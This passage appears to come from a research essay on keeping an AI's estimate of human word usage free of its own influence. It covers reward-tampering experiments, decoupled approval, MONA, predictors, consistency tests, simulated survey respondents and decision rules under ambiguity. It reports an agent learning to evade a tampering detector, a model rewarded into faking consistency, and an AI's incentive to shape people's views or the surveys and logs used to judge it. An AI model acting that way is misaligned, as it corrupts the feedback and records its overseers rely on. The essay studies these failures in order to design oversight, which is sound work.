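| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalised agent learnt to get around the detector by moving two blocks alternately, a little at a time. Much of the improvement came before decoupling, because the approval agents considered only the approval for their next action and so had no reason to create opportunities for tampering later. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, about the rate for an agent with nothing to gain from tampering.

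The theoretical guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that tampering raises the feedback on every action equally. Uesato and colleagues say that this assumption fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback specifically for questions about the same action. An AI that tells people that tailored messages are friendly reminders does this, because it raises approval for sending tailored messages in particular. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the case that matters most here. Decoupled approval also records what people approve of now, and they may already have adopted the AI's criteria.

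*MONA* (2025) develops the short-sighted part of this approach. The AI optimises over a short horizon, and an overseer who looks further ahead rewards actions that seem useful for later. The AI then has little reason to spend three years weakening a word, because training doesn't credit it with the permissions it would gain at the end. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) takes up a problem the original left open, that this protection may weaken as approval comes to depend on results. If the overseer approved of whatever had raised sales last quarter, the incentive to weaken the word would return.

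A designer can also have a system that doesn't act make the estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI that only forms hypotheses and calculates probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) separates such a predictor from the code that acts on its answers. The paper warns that training the predictor on what happens after its answers would bring back the pressure to steer events.

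The company's choice of predictor can also reintroduce that pressure. Suppose the true share is 60%, and the company tries 20 honest predictors whose errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 45% on average. If the company keeps that predictor because it permits the most messages, the estimate will favor the company even though no predictor had a stake in the result. An outside body could prevent this by choosing the predictor. But a predictor that has no stake and was chosen without bias still needs a prior to decide between the drift model and the AI model.

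### Why a consistent answer can be wrong

If nobody can check a model's answer against the truth, researchers can still check it against the model's other answers. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called *double counterfactual consistency*. The model answers a question, answers it again after an imagined change, and answers a third time after a second change that undoes the first. The first and third answers should match.

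In one example, Pamela uses an ounce of sunscreen every hour and needs four 8-ounce bottles for her holiday. If she used it every two hours, she would need two. One model got both answers right, but when it tried to undo the change, it also doubled the size of the bottles and answered two again instead of four. The test is good at catching this kind of mistake. When the researchers discarded inconsistent attempts and let models try again, accuracy rose for most models on altered school mathematics problems, but results on altered programming problems were mixed.

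Applied to usage, the test would start from the current share of 40%, ask for the share without the AI, and then ask for the share after putting the AI back. If the model thinks that removing the AI changes the share by e points, and that restoring the AI reverses this, its final answer is

40% + e − e = 40%.

A model passes the consistency test whatever the value of e. The drift model stays at 40% throughout, while the AI model goes from 40% to 70% and back to 40%. Both are consistent, but at least one is wrong. Lin and colleagues see this separation of consistency from accuracy as an advantage, because they want to measure causal reasoning separately from knowledge. For a deferential goal, however, the whole difficulty is getting an accurate value of e, which the test doesn't check.

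Rewarding consistency can also teach a model to appear consistent when it isn't. Lin and colleagues deliberately trained one small model on this reward for longer than they recommend. In one problem, it wrongly concluded that 55 was at least 63 and answered 55. Its reasoning in the third step supported a different answer, but it repeated 55. Asking the model the three questions separately makes this shortcut harder but takes more computation.

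A test with independent marking criteria can find errors that a consistency check can't. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues asked models to rewrite short stories to reflect an imagined change. In one story, a professor has noticed that the sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the way to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked what would have happened if he had played the music, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sky was clear, as if the music affected the weather.

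Three leading models from the first half of 2026 averaged 53.94% on 2,377 such stories, and they were especially prone to changing things that the imagined event would not have affected. A model estimating usage without the AI might make the same mistake by also imagining a society with less targeted selling. The question about the clouds has an agreed answer because everyone knows that music doesn't affect the weather, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how the AI affects people's use of "manipulation". A high score on such stories therefore wouldn't validate a model's estimate of the AI's influence.

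### Language models as stand-ins for people

If no uninfluenced people are left to survey, a researcher might ask a language model to answer as such people would have. Recent tests give limited support for using models to imitate even present-day people. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports experiments for the polling firm Verasight. Simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight has a commercial interest in human surveys, but others have also found problems with simulated responses. Pew Research Center says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

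*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 37 models on how well they imitated survey respondents. The best scored 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a simple statistical model fitted to other respondents and 0.89 for real answers from the same people. The models usually got the direction of major effects right, which may be enough for planning a study but is not enough for a 50% threshold.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) catalogues how researchers have validated simulated respondents, for instance by comparing the average and spread of the simulated answers with those in the World Values Survey. All of these tests need human answers to compare with, and no survey provides them for a world without the AI. A model that imitates current speakers perfectly would reproduce their 40%.

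According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), asking a current model to forget recent years doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of them. Underwood (2025) reports in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that after a modern model was trained further on old texts, its imitations fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from real historical writing.

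A language model with an early cut-off avoids most of this. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model whose training text ends in that year. The model assigns lower probabilities to later events than to earlier ones, while a modern model showed little difference. The 1913 model's developers trained it to follow instructions using responses taken directly from historical documents, since a modern AI's answers could have introduced modern views. Researchers could check a similar model with a November 2022 cut-off against surveys from that year, but, as with any frozen record, they would still have to estimate the drift since then.

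### Correcting many model answers with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* combines cheap model predictions with a small human survey:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (human answer − prediction) among the people surveyed.

Suppose a model predicts that 52% of a million people call the message "manipulation". Among 400 of them whom researchers also interview, the model predicts 50%, but only 38% do. The model's prediction is 12 points too high in this group, so the researchers subtract 12 points from 52% and estimate 40%. Even a badly biased model need not bias the estimate, because the interviews measure its error.

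The predictions only add precision. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) shows that if a well-calibrated model explains a fraction R² of the variation in people's answers, n interviews combined with its predictions are about as precise as n ÷ (1 − R²) interviews alone. With an R² of 0.10, 1,000 interviews are as precise as about 1,110. Across 83 questions from two large American surveys, models trained on survey data gave gains of about 7% to 12% when estimating averages, and language models gave smaller gains.

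A small human sample can correct a large bias in simulated survey answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports reducing bias to within 5% with as few as 100 human responses. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) finds that some questions need more human interviews than others. For example, a model might correctly predict who would pay extra for an oat-milk latte but be wrong about who wants to ban gas stoves. Questions about the word "manipulation" are probably more like the gas stove question, and so would need more interviews.

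The correction fails if the AI has influenced the people interviewed. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70% of people would have applied the word without the AI's influence. Researchers interview 400 exposed people, find that 40% apply it, and calculate an error of −30 points. The corrected estimate is 70 − 30 = 40%. The method has replaced the right answer with current usage, and it would give 40% whatever the model predicted, because the human answers determine the result.

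Wei and Zhu require the survey and the larger file to represent the same population, and they don't claim that the method extends to a different one. Speakers in a world without the AI are a different population. If researchers had kept interviews from before deployment, they could use those for the correction and accurately estimate usage when the interviews took place, but the estimate would again leave out later drift.

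### Acting without a point estimate

A designer can also let the AI act only if every value within the bounds permits it. Assuming the AI only made people drop the word, the range was 40% to 91%. Some of that range is above the 50% threshold, so the AI is not allowed to send the message. Researchers obtained the range while a quarter of speakers were unexposed. If everyone had been exposed, the upper end would be 100%, and the AI still would not be allowed to send it.

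Under this rule, the AI gains nothing by arguing for 42% over 66%, since both are inside the range. It gains only by lowering the upper end of the range below 50%, which requires a new assumption, such as the earlier one that the AI only made people take up the word. The rule therefore limits a self-serving AI only if someone else chooses the assumptions.

One objection is that the rule forbids almost everything. Once everybody has been exposed to the AI, the records alone can't narrow down what share of people would have applied the word to an act without the AI. It could be anything from 0% to 100%. For example, the records can't rule out that most people would have called a weather forecast "manipulation". Carroll and colleagues found the same problem with preferences, where some cautious ways of scoring an AI made inaction the only optimal choice.

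One reply is to add assumptions that nearly everyone accepts. Suppose people agree that natural drift can't have moved the share who call an act manipulation by more than 20 points since deployment. If 2% called a weather forecast manipulation before deployment, at most 22% would do so now without the AI, so the rule permits the forecast. It permits any act that started below 30% and forbids any that started at 70% or more. Acts in between stay undecided, and the rule forbids them too. The rule then forbids far fewer acts unnecessarily, but the assumption doesn't help with new kinds of act, which have no share from before deployment. Manski argues that conclusions from weak assumptions can win agreement among people who disagree about stronger ones, and that if the range is still wide, researchers should admit it.

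Another reply is that the rule counts only one kind of mistake. It resembles *maximin*, which chooses the action with the best worst case. Manski favours *minimax regret*, which chooses the action with the smallest possible maximum regret. An action's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best available action would have. Suppose again that sending the message is worth 1 point if people would have accepted it and −3 if not, that either is possible, and that not sending it is worth zero. Sending then risks a regret of 3 and not sending risks a regret of 1, so the better choice under both criteria is not to send the message.

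Minimax regret and maximin disagree when refusing could mean losing a large benefit. If the message reminds people about cancer screening and is worth 5 points when acceptable, not sending it risks a regret of 5, while sending it still risks a regret of 3. Minimax regret therefore now favours sending. Maximin still favours refusing, because sending could score −3 and not sending scores zero.

Manski also considers treating only part of a population. With G as the possible gain from sending and L as the possible loss, his formula becomes

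share of people who get the message = G ÷ (G + L).

That means sending the original message to a quarter of the population and the screening reminder to five eighths. For the original message, the largest possible regret falls from 1 to 0.75, whatever the truth turns out to be. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. The approach suits a planner who weighs benefits against harms. But if the goal is to prohibit manipulation, sending the message to a quarter of the population may mean manipulating all of those people. The fractions also depend on the points, so a company could justify sending its messages to more people by exaggerating their value.

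Poor evidence can also be useful under minimax regret. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a planner who must use an experiment on one population to choose a treatment for another, where the effect may differ by up to b. If the experiment's standard error is 2 points and the effect otherwise carries over in full, the planner should simply follow the result only if b is at most about 2.5 points. Beyond that, the best rule adds some randomness, and if the ambiguity is severe enough, it ignores the data and gives each option an even chance.

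Under minimax regret, an AI would send half of its messages when the evidence was worthless, so it would gain from bad records if good ones would have led to all its messages being forbidden. Under the stricter rule, bad records would leave it unable to send any messages, so it would have a reason to help researchers keep good records whenever it expected them to show that its messages were allowed. A designer who chooses minimax regret should therefore make sure that the AI has no control over the surveys and logs.
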